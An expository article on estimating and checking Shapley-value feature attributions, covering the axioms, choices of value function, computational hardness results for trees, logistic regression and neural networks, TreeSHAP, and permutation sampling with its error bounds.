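# Estimating and Checking Feature Attributions in Models with Many Inputs

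## What does a feature attribution say, and what is a Shapley value?

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.8, while the average applicant gets 0.5. An attribution splits the difference of 0.3 into signed numbers, one each for the applicant's income, their age and an earlier default. A feature is any unit of input that receives one of these numbers. It can be a column of a table, a patch of an image, a word or a sentence. The letter $d$ stands for the number of features.

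A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so each feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and a reference value, such as the average. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no single coefficient per feature. Many attribution methods therefore remove features and record how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes these methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the effects as one number per feature.

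The Shapley value is the best-known way to do the condensing. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to put a value on taking part in a cooperative game, where players earn a joint payoff and have to share it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied it to single predictions of a classifier, with the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several existing attribution methods share one additive form, and proposed Shapley values as the common standard under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Most people who use Shapley values in machine learning come across them through the SHAP software package.

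### Why removing one feature at a time misleads

The simplest use of removal is leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time from the full input and measures how far the output falls. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) lists it with the Shapley value as a way to summarise removal. Leave-one-out needs only $d+1$ evaluations for $d$ features, but it gives misleading attributions when features can substitute for each other.

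Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the fault with a model that computes "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" on an input where both are 1. If either value is hidden, the output is still certain to be 1 because the other value guarantees it. Leave-one-out therefore gives both features a score of zero, although the output depends on nothing else.

Their remedy is to look at every subset of the features. If neither value is known, and 0 and 1 are equally likely for each, the expected output is 3/4. Knowing either value alone raises it to 1. The Shapley value splits this increase of 1/4 equally, giving each feature 1/8.

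### Coalitions and the formula

A coalition $S$ is a set of features that we keep when we remove the rest. The value function $v$ assigns to each coalition $S$ the model's output $v(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are present. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in the value function when $i$ is added, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$.

A feature has many marginal contributions, one for each coalition it could join. The Shapley value is a weighted average of them:

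$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the sum runs over all coalitions without $i$. The weights of all coalitions of a given size add up to $1/d$. With three features, for example, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the two coalitions of one feature have weight 1/6 each, and the coalition of both other features has weight 1/3.

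A second form of the formula says the same thing in terms of orders. Line the features up in some order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change at the moment it arrives. Then average over all $d!$ orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ is an order and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in it. The two forms agree by counting. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders before $i$, and the remaining features in $(d-|S|-1)!$ orders after it, so exactly $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of the $d!$ orders have $S$ in front of $i$.

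### A worked example

Take a model with three features and this value function:

| Features present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The three features can be added in six orders. For instance, in the order 2, 3, 1, feature 2 raises the output from 0 to 0.2, feature 3 raises it to 0.8, and feature 1 adds the last 0.2.

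| Order of arrival | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Leave-one-out gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 for the same model. Feature 1 drops from first place to last because features 2 and 3 together already give an output of 0.8, so adding feature 1 raises it by only 0.2. These numbers correctly measure how much the output falls when one feature is deleted from the full input. This is a different quantity from the Shapley value, not a poor estimate of it, and the three numbers add up to 0.9 although the output is 1.

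Štrumbelj and Kononenko also derive Shapley values from interactions. A coalition's interaction is what remains of its value after subtracting everything that its smaller subsets already account for. In the example, the single features account for 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} add nothing, the pair {2, 3} adds 0.5, and all three features together add −0.3. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally among the features involved. Feature 3 gets 0.1 for itself, half of 0.5, and a third of −0.3, which makes 0.25. Less than half of this score reflects what feature 3 does alone, which can't be seen from the score itself.

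### Four axioms

Many other rules would turn those eight values into three scores. The case for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the value with all features and the value with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
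- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley himself needed only three axioms. The statement of them in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* folds efficiency and dummy into one.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the proof that only the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms. The proof starts with a value function that equals 1 if the coalition contains every member of some group $T$, and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ score 0 by the dummy axiom. Members of $T$ have equal scores by symmetry, and those scores add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets $1/|T|$. Every value function with $v(\text{none})=0$ is a weighted sum of such functions in exactly one way, so linearity determines all its scores. In the three-feature example, the weights are the interaction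 amounts computed above.

Without symmetry, scores can depend on how the features are numbered. A rule that uses only the order 1, 2, 3, and so reports 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, has this problem even though it satisfies efficiency, dummy and linearity. Lundberg and Lee had argued that a set of three other properties makes symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, refuted this with a similar fixed-order rule. For a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, the rule gives the last feature all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each about a third.

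### What it means to remove a feature

All four axioms concern $v$, not the model. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, stress that a machine-learning model is not by itself a coalitional game, because it needs a complete input. A loan model, for example, has no natural output for an applicant without an age. Someone has to choose a replacement for the missing value. This replacement, called the baseline, can be a single value or a distribution. Three choices are common. Below, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$.

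With a **fixed baseline** $b$, each removed feature takes its value from one reference input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

This takes one model call per coalition, but the scores depend heavily on $b$. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model of height, weight and gender and a baseline of all zeros. If the data code "male" as 0, gender gets a score of 0 for a male person. If the data instead code "male" as 1, and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, gender gets a score of −10.

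The **interventional** value function replaces the removed features with values from other rows of the data and averages the outputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The rows come from the whole data distribution, regardless of the values in $x_S$. The results, also called marginal or random-baseline Shapley values, are the averages of the fixed-baseline Shapley values over all those rows. They therefore don't depend on a single reference input, but the method can combine feature values that never occur together.

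The **conditional** value function averages only over replacements that fit the features still present:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

If a person's weight is present and their body mass index is missing, the replacement value comes from people of that weight. This requires the distribution of the missing features given the present ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. Estimating it by counting matching rows rarely works because exact matches are scarce. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone in a data set will share.

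Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function. Because this function is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that features are independent. For linear models, they simplified further by using a fixed baseline at the feature averages. The term "SHAP value" has since referred to several quantities. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional form standard, while Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, point out that two popular algorithms, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, typically compute the interventional form. To interpret a published SHAP value, readers therefore need to know which value function the software used.

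Fixed-baseline, interventional and conditional Shapley values are sometimes equal. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the interventional and conditional values are equal when the features are independent. If the model is also linear and the fixed baseline is set to the feature averages, all three are equal. For a linear model, that baseline gives the interventional values even when the features are correlated, because the average output of a linear function is its output at the average input. Independence is not necessary for the interventional and conditional values to be equal. For example, a model with constant output gives every feature zero under all three methods, however correlated the features are.

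With correlated features the gap can be large. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through a model with two binary features that simply returns the first, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data the two features are always equal, and each is 1 half of the time. Take the input (1, 1), where the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2:

| Features present | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
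|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of features 1 and 2 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

Under the conditional function, learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the second feature gets half the credit although the model never uses it. The dummy axiom still holds, because feature 2 changes the conditional $v$. The axiom applies to the value function, but people tend to read it as a guarantee about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in ordinary data when they fitted a linear model to diabetes records. The model ignored seven of its ten features. Conditional Shapley values computed from the training data gave those seven non-zero scores, whereas fixed-baseline values gave them zero.

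Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional function is the right one, because changing one of a model's inputs is an intervention on the model and does not alter the other inputs. Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for learning which features the model's formula uses, and conditional values for learning what information the model depends on, for instance when it might pick up a protected characteristic through a correlated feature. Their position seems more useful, provided that whoever reports the scores also states their purpose, but both value functions have critics.

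### Two things that may be unknown

The model, the input and the value function together determine the Shapley values exactly. The values may still be unknown, because computing them exactly generally takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$ for $d$ features. Estimation error is the distance between an estimate and the exact values. In the three-feature example, an estimate of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 is off by at most 0.02. Readers can check this against the table of orders, and the same check would work in principle for thirty features, given enough computing time. The conditional case is more complicated because an estimator has to approximate $v$ itself as well as the average over coalitions.

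The correct explanation of the model is unknown in a different way, because evaluating $v$ more times will not reveal it. Faithfulness is the extent to which an attribution reflects how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, refer to the model's "true reasoning process". They argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation loses something by simplifying. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it more modestly, as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. This should be easier to test because behaviour is observable, but the measures in use can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

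Janzing's two-feature model shows that attributions can have no estimation error and still be unfaithful to the model. The conditional scores of 1/4 and 1/4 are exact, but they wrongly indicate that the model uses the second feature, and more computation would not fix this. A rough estimate of the interventional values, say 0.45 and 0.04, has a larger estimation error but gives a better picture of which inputs the model uses. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) treats attribution error as a check on the mathematics and expects faithfulness to vary with the value function.

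Plausibility is the extent to which an attribution looks right to people, and it is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people work with an explanation. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

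An attribution can also be faithful to the model and still look wrong to an expert. Suppose a network trained on X-rays recognises the hospital from a label in the corner and bases its diagnosis on that. A faithful attribution would give most of the credit to the label. A radiologist would find this absurd, but it would reveal a flaw that anyone checking the model needs to know about.

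## Why can exact Shapley values not be computed for most large models?

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition. Each of the $d$ features is either in a coalition or out of it, so there are $2^d$ coalitions, and every added feature doubles the number. The times below assume a computer that evaluates a million coalitions a second:

| Features | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1 second |
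| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features and point out that evaluating $v$ itself takes computation. If an interventional value function averages over 100 rows of data, each coalition takes 100 model calls, so 20 features take about 100 million. If each word is a feature, a paragraph of text can easily have 100 features.

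Someone who can only query the model must evaluate every coalition to compute exact Shapley values, because each $v(S)$ has a non-zero weight in the formula and could take any value. The weights are tiny, though, which leaves room for good estimates. With 100 features, changing the value of a single 50-feature coalition by 1 moves each score by only about $2\times10^{-31}$.

### Does it help to know the model's formula?

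Shapley values can usually be computed exactly only if the model has some structure to exploit, according to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026). In a linear model with $d$ features and a fixed baseline, for example, all $2^{d-1}$ marginal contributions of a feature are equal, so one multiplication gives its exact score. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) states that without such structure, Shapley values have to be estimated when a model has a medium or large number of features.

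In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) studied models whose features are independent and each have finitely many values. They proved that Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the model's expected output, meaning its average over all possible inputs, can be too. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as $d^3$.

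One direction of the proof follows directly from the efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its expected output. Subtracting the sum of the scores from the output therefore gives the expected output.

The other direction uses the fact that the Shapley weights depend only on a coalition's size. The score of feature $i$ therefore depends only on the total value $V_k$ of all coalitions of $k$ other features, for each size $k$, both with and without feature $i$ added. There are $n=d-1$ other features, so each case has $n+1$ unknown totals.

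To find the totals, choose a number $z>0$ and form coalitions at random. Each of the $n$ other features keeps its value from $x$ with probability $z/(1+z)$, and otherwise takes a random value from its usual distribution. Let $E_z$ be the average output under this mixture. A particular coalition of $k$ features comes up with probability $z^k/(1+z)^n$, so

$$(1+z)^n E_z = V_0+zV_1+z^2V_2+\dots+z^nV_n.$$

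The features are still independent under the mixture, so $E_z$ is an expected output of the same model with different probabilities for the feature values. Computing it for $n+1$ different values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which always have exactly one solution.

In the "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" example, both features are 1, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when its value is unknown. With feature 1 absent, setting $z=1$ makes $x_2$ equal to 1 with probability 3/4, so the average output is 7/8 and $V_0+V_1=2\times 7/8=7/4$. With $z=2$, the average output is 11/12, so $V_0+2V_1=3\times 11/12=11/4$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $V_1=1$, so $V_0=3/4$. With feature 1 present, the output is always 1, so both totals are 1. The two coalition sizes have weight 1/2 each, so the score is $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac34)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac18$, the same as before.

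For 100 features this takes 200 expected outputs per feature, or 20,000 in all, instead of $10^{30}$ coalition values. So for someone who knows the model's formula and can assume the features are independent, the obstacle is averaging the model's output over its inputs, rather than the number of coalitions. With 100 binary features there are $2^{100}$ possible inputs, as many as there are coalitions.

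### Why logistic regression is already hard

The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. Two examples are counting the inputs that make a logical formula true and counting the ways to colour a graph with three colours. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Most computer scientists believe that no #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it. The better-known class NP contains the corresponding yes-or-no problems of deciding whether a solution exists.

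Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, adds up weighted features and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing its expected output is #P-hard, even if every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their proof uses number partitioning, the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

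The numbers 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6. Suppose a logistic regression has one feature per number, with a weight proportional to the number, and a curve so steep that the output is almost 1 if the selected numbers add up to more than 3 and almost 0 otherwise. Each of the eight possible selections can be paired with its complement. If the two sums in a pair differ, exactly one of them is above 3, so the pair contributes one output of almost 1. If they are equal, the pair contributes none. Three selections have sums above 3, so the expected output is about 3/8. It would be about 4/8 if none of the four pairs were an equal split, so there must be one equal split, 3 against 1 and 2. The same arithmetic works for any list of numbers if the curve is steep enough. A fast algorithm for the expected output of any logistic regression would therefore also count equal splits quickly, and by the efficiency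 axiom so would a fast algorithm for exact Shapley values.

A neuron with a sigmoid (S-shaped) activation is a logistic regression. Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks built from such neurons is therefore at least as hard as computing them for logistic regression.

These worst-case results rule out a fast algorithm that works for every model in the class, but the Shapley values of a particular model may still be easy to compute. For instance, if the weights of a logistic regression are small whole numbers, one can count how often each possible sum occurs and calculate the average from those counts. The difficulty also depends on which output one explains. The same model's log-odds, the sum before the logistic function is applied, are linear in the features, so their Shapley values take one multiplication each.

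### The same model can be easy or hard

Real features are rarely independent, and then the choice of value function matters. Marzouk and colleagues compared models, value functions and distributions. In the summary below, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard assumptions:

| Model | Fixed baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles for regression | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for independent features, otherwise hard |
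| Weighted automata | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for independent features, otherwise hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote for a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks (sigmoid, or recurrent with ReLU) | hard | hard | hard even for independent features |

Marzouk and colleagues obtained the results for trees and linear models by translating these models into weighted automata, which read a sequence and multiply one matrix per symbol. They considered independent features, distributions consisting of the rows of a data set, and hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes and generates one feature at each step. The polynomial entries for the fixed-baseline and interventional functions hold for all of these distributions.

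In the first row, interventional values take polynomial time and conditional values are hard, even though the tree and the data are the same. An interventional calculation can treat each row of data as a separate fixed baseline and average the results. A conditional calculation has to find, for each coalition, the rows that match the input on exactly those features. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the conditional calculation is #P-hard on a data set, even for models that return a single feature unchanged. The expected output of such a model can be computed in one pass over the rows, so computing Shapley values is no longer equivalent in difficulty to computing expected outputs once the features are dependent.

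Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks even with a fixed baseline, where each coalition takes a single model call. Marzouk and colleagues prove this with a voting game, in which each player has some number of votes and a coalition wins if it reaches a quota. Deciding whether a player can ever change the result is already a hard problem. A small sigmoid network can simulate the game, and a player's Shapley value exceeds a certain threshold only if the player changes the result for some coalition.

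Their proof for tree ensembles is easier to follow. It starts with a logical formula made of $m$ clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause gets a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature is 1. Another $m-1$ trees always vote 0, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all $m$ clause trees vote 1. The input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, so each coalition corresponds to one assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. The extra feature has a positive Shapley value if and only if at least one of these assignments makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is a classic hard problem in NP.

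Voting makes exact Shapley values hard to compute for these tree ensembles. If an ensemble instead adds or averages its trees' outputs, a user can compute the values for each tree and add or average them, because Shapley values are linear. So an exact explanation of a forest's average score can take little computation even when an exact explanation of its majority decision is infeasible.

### TreeSHAP and its disputed conditional version

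The reason exact Shapley values are easy to compute for a single decision tree is clearest with a fixed baseline. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. If a feature on the path to a leaf fails its tests with both its input value and its baseline value, no coalition leads to that leaf. Otherwise, let $p$ be the number of features on the path that pass only with their input value, and $q$ the number that pass only with their baseline value. The rest pass either way and can be ignored. The tree reaches the leaf exactly when the coalition contains all $p$ input-only features and none of the $q$ baseline-only features.

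Now let the features arrive in random order. An input-only feature switches the leaf on if it arrives after the other $p-1$ and before all $q$ baseline-only features, which happens with probability

$$\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}.$$

Its share is this probability times the leaf's prediction. A baseline-only feature switches the leaf off with probability $p!\,(q-1)!/(p+q)!$, and its share has the opposite sign. Adding the shares over all leaves gives exact Shapley values, and averaging them over many baseline rows gives exact interventional values. A tree with 1,000 leaves and 100 rows needs 100,000 leaf calculations, however many features the data have. TreeSHAP, the tree algorithm in the SHAP package, has an interventional version that uses this structure.

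TreeSHAP does not always compute exact conditional values. Lundberg, Erion and Lee, who introduced it in 2018, claimed that it did so in polynomial time, but users disputed this in online discussions, and Van den Broeck and colleagues supplied a counterexample. Their data set has six rows with two binary features: (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. The tree tests $x_1$ first and then $x_2$. If only $x_2=0$ is known, three rows match, two of them with $x_1=0$, so the correct conditional expectation gives weight 2/3 to the prediction for (0,0) and 1/3 to the prediction for (1,0). The algorithm gives each a weight of 1/2, because at the test of the missing feature $x_1$ it weights the two branches by how many of all six rows went each way, ignoring that $x_2$ is 0.

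If the tree tests $x_2$ first, the same algorithm returns the correct weights of 2/3 and 1/3. So two trees that make identical predictions can get different scores because they test the inputs in a different order. No repair will make the algorithm both exact and fast on every data set, since computing conditional values on data sets is #P-hard. Users of TreeSHAP should check which version they are running. The interventional version is safer if they want values with a clear definition.

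### Circuits, tensor trains and narrow networks

Trees belong to a larger family of models with exact algorithms. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact algorithm for classifiers in the form of logical circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, with independent features. The circuit must be decomposable, meaning that the inputs of an AND gate never share a feature, and deterministic, meaning that at most one input of an OR gate can be true at a time. Expected outputs are then easy to compute, because the probabilities multiply at an AND gate and add up at an OR gate.

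One example is a circuit that accepts a conference paper if the paper follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result, or has no such result but offers both a new framework and nice applications. If each feature is independently true half of the time, the probability of acceptance is $\tfrac12(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12)=\tfrac5{16}$. For a paper with everything except the deep result, the exact Shapley values are 23/64 for following the guidelines, −9/64 for the missing result, and 15/64 each for the framework and the applications. They add up to 11/16, which is the difference between the circuit's output of 1 for this paper and the average output of 5/16.

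The algorithm works through the circuit from the inputs upwards and keeps separate totals for each coalition size at every gate. Its running time is proportional to the number of connections times $d^2$. The circuit must be both decomposable and deterministic. Any circuit can be rewritten without AND gates, which makes it automatically decomposable, or without OR gates, which makes it automatically deterministic, so if either property alone were enough, exact Shapley values would be easy to compute for every circuit. Programs can convert random forests and some neural networks into circuits with both properties, but the conversion itself may take exponential time.

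Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extended the exact computation of interventional values to tensor trains. In a tensor train, each feature value selects a small matrix, and the output is the product of these matrices in order. The average takes little computation because one can average the matrices for each feature first and then multiply the results, just as $(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)(c_1+c_2)$ is easier to compute as written than after multiplying out its eight terms. The multiplications can also run in parallel, in pairs and then in pairs of pairs, so with enough processors the time grows only with a power of $\log d$. Decision trees, tree ensembles that add their outputs, and linear models can be translated into tensor trains. For general tensor networks, whose arrays can connect in any pattern, computing the exact values is #P-hard.

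They also used tensor trains to study binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. If the width (the number of neurons per layer) is fixed, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, however deep the network is. Fixing the depth instead does not help, because the problem is already hard with one hidden layer. The time to convert a network into a tensor train contains the factor $R^W$, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the number of inputs that have to agree before a neuron switches on. With $R=10$, a width of 5 gives a factor of 100,000 and a width of 50 gives $10^{50}$. This helps with very narrow networks, but most practical networks are much wider.

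Researchers have found exact algorithms for several other kinds of model, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* lists Gaussian processes, product-kernel models and certain graph neural networks among them. For neural networks without such structure, *Verified SHAP* (2026) addresses the weaker problem of finding provable bounds on the exact interventional values.

### When even an approximation is hard

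Some counting problems are hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. For example, a fast randomised algorithm can estimate to within 1 per cent how many inputs satisfy a formula in disjunctive normal form, which is an OR of ANDs such as "(a AND b) OR (c AND NOT d)". Arenas and colleagues proved that the Shapley values of such formulas are hard even to approximate. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative error below 100 per cent, even with a probability of only 3/4, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which few experts believe.

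The proof adds a new feature $x$ to a formula and considers the score of $x$ in "formula OR $x$", for an input where $x$ is 1. This score is exactly 0 if the formula is always true, because $x$ then never changes the output, and positive if the formula is false for even one input. An estimate within 50 per cent of the score would also be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would show whether the formula is always true, which is a hard problem to solve.

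The hardness persists for formulas without NOT in which each AND joins at most two features, so it is not limited to contrived formulas with scores at or near zero. It holds even though it is trivial to tell whether such a formula is always true. The proof for this case relies on the difficulty of estimating the size of the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a graph. For formulas without NOT in which each AND joins up to three features, even deciding which of two features has the higher score is hard. A user who needs only a ranking is therefore no better off in the worst case.

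Random sampling can still estimate Shapley values to within a fixed absolute error. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, sampling can estimate any feature's score to within 0.01 with high probability, and the number of samples needed for one feature does not grow with $d$. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns relative error, where the allowed error shrinks in proportion to the score.

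An OR of $d$ features shows how much absolute and relative error can differ. If all features are 1, symmetry and efficiency give each of them a score of $1/(d\,2^d)$, which is 1/8 for two features and about $8\times10^{-33}$ for 100. With 100 features, a sampler that fills in missing features at random would almost certainly never draw an input for which the model outputs 0, so it would report a score of 0 for every feature. This estimate has a negligible absolute error but a relative error of 100 per cent. Arenas and colleagues' proof about connected nodes also depends on distinguishing between exponentially small scores.

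This is reassuring for most users, who don't need to know which of two features has the larger score if both are around $10^{-33}$. The imprecision matters more to an auditor who wants proof that a protected characteristic has no effect at all, because sampling cannot distinguish a score of exactly 0 from a very small one. Absolute error can also be too coarse for ordinary scores when there are many features. If 1,000 features share a difference of 0.3 and all their scores are positive, the average score is 0.0003. An error of 0.01 would hardly matter for a feature that scores 0.2, but it is more than thirty times that average.

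## How does random sampling estimate Shapley values?

A feature's Shapley value is an average over $d!$ orders of arrival, and a modest random sample is often enough to estimate an average. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace the idea back to 1960, when Mann and Shapley applied it to voting in the electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed it into a method for cooperative games in general. Its usual name is permutation sampling, because an order of the features is a permutation:

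1. Draw an order of the $d$ features at random, with all $d!$ orders equally likely.
2. Start with no features, add them one at a time in that order, and evaluate $v$ after each addition.
3. Credit each feature with the change at the moment it arrived.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average the changes for each feature.

One order takes $d+1$ evaluations and yields one marginal contribution for every feature. Measuring the $d$ contributions separately would take $2d$ evaluations, but within an order every evaluation except the first and last is used twice, as the value after adding one feature and before adding the next. Later orders need only $d-1$ new evaluations, since every order starts with no features and ends with all of them, and those two evaluations can be reused.

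Suppose the first two orders drawn in the three-feature example are (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2). The first gives features 1, 2 and 3 contributions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Averaging these gives estimates of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, while the exact values are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The changes along any order add up to the full difference, which is 1 here, so the estimates have the correct total even when the individual scores are inaccurate.

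The method is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated runs, because every order is equally likely. It is also consistent in the statistical sense, because its error shrinks towards zero as the number of orders grows. Work on Shapley estimators often uses "consistent" more strictly, to mean that a method is exact once it has evaluated every coalition. Permutation sampling is not consistent in this sense. The orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 together visit all eight coalitions of the example, but their averages of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33 are not the exact scores. The formula gives the exact scores from the same eight values, so permutation sampling leaves some of its information unused.

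With an interventional value function, each $v(S)$ is an average over rows of data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid computing that average by drawing one random order and one random background instance for each sample. Features that precede $i$ in the order take their values from the input, later features take theirs from the background instance, and the sample is the change in output when $i$ switches from its background value to its input value. This takes two model calls, where averaging over 100 rows would take 200. The estimate is still unbiased, but single samples vary more. For a linear model, the order makes no difference, so one order averaged over all the rows gives exact scores, and picking rows at random only adds noise.

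### How many orders are enough?

The answer depends on how much a feature's marginal contributions vary from order to order. In the example, feature 1 contributes 0.5 in four of the six orders and 0.2 in the other two. The mean is 0.4 and the variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{4\,(0.5-0.4)^2+2\,(0.2-0.4)^2}{6}=0.02.$$

The average over $n$ independent orders has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Its standard error, the typical size of the estimation error, is the square root of this variance. For feature 1, which has a variance of 0.02, a standard error of 0.01 takes $0.02/0.01^2=200$ orders. Features 2 and 3 have a variance of 0.0325 and need 325. Sampling is unnecessary with only eight coalitions, but the same calculation applies to a model with 100 features.

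The standard error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and therefore as $1/\sqrt m$ for a budget of $m$ evaluations. Halving the error takes four times as many evaluations, and gaining another decimal place takes a hundred times as many, or 20,000 orders for feature 1. A small budget is usually enough to find the features with large scores, but ranking features with nearly equal scores can take far more evaluations.

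A standard error describes typical errors and guarantees nothing about a single run. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, obtain a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range $r$ between a feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. The error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

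$$n\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For outputs between 0 and 1, marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, so $r=2$. Keeping the error below 0.01 with 99 per cent probability then takes about 106,000 orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat the average as normally distributed and get about 65,000 samples per feature for the same target in the worst case. Maleki and colleagues criticize Castro, Gómez and Tejada for using this approximation, because it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples and its error for a finite number is unknown. They are right, but the approximation is usually close with thousands of samples and bounded outputs.

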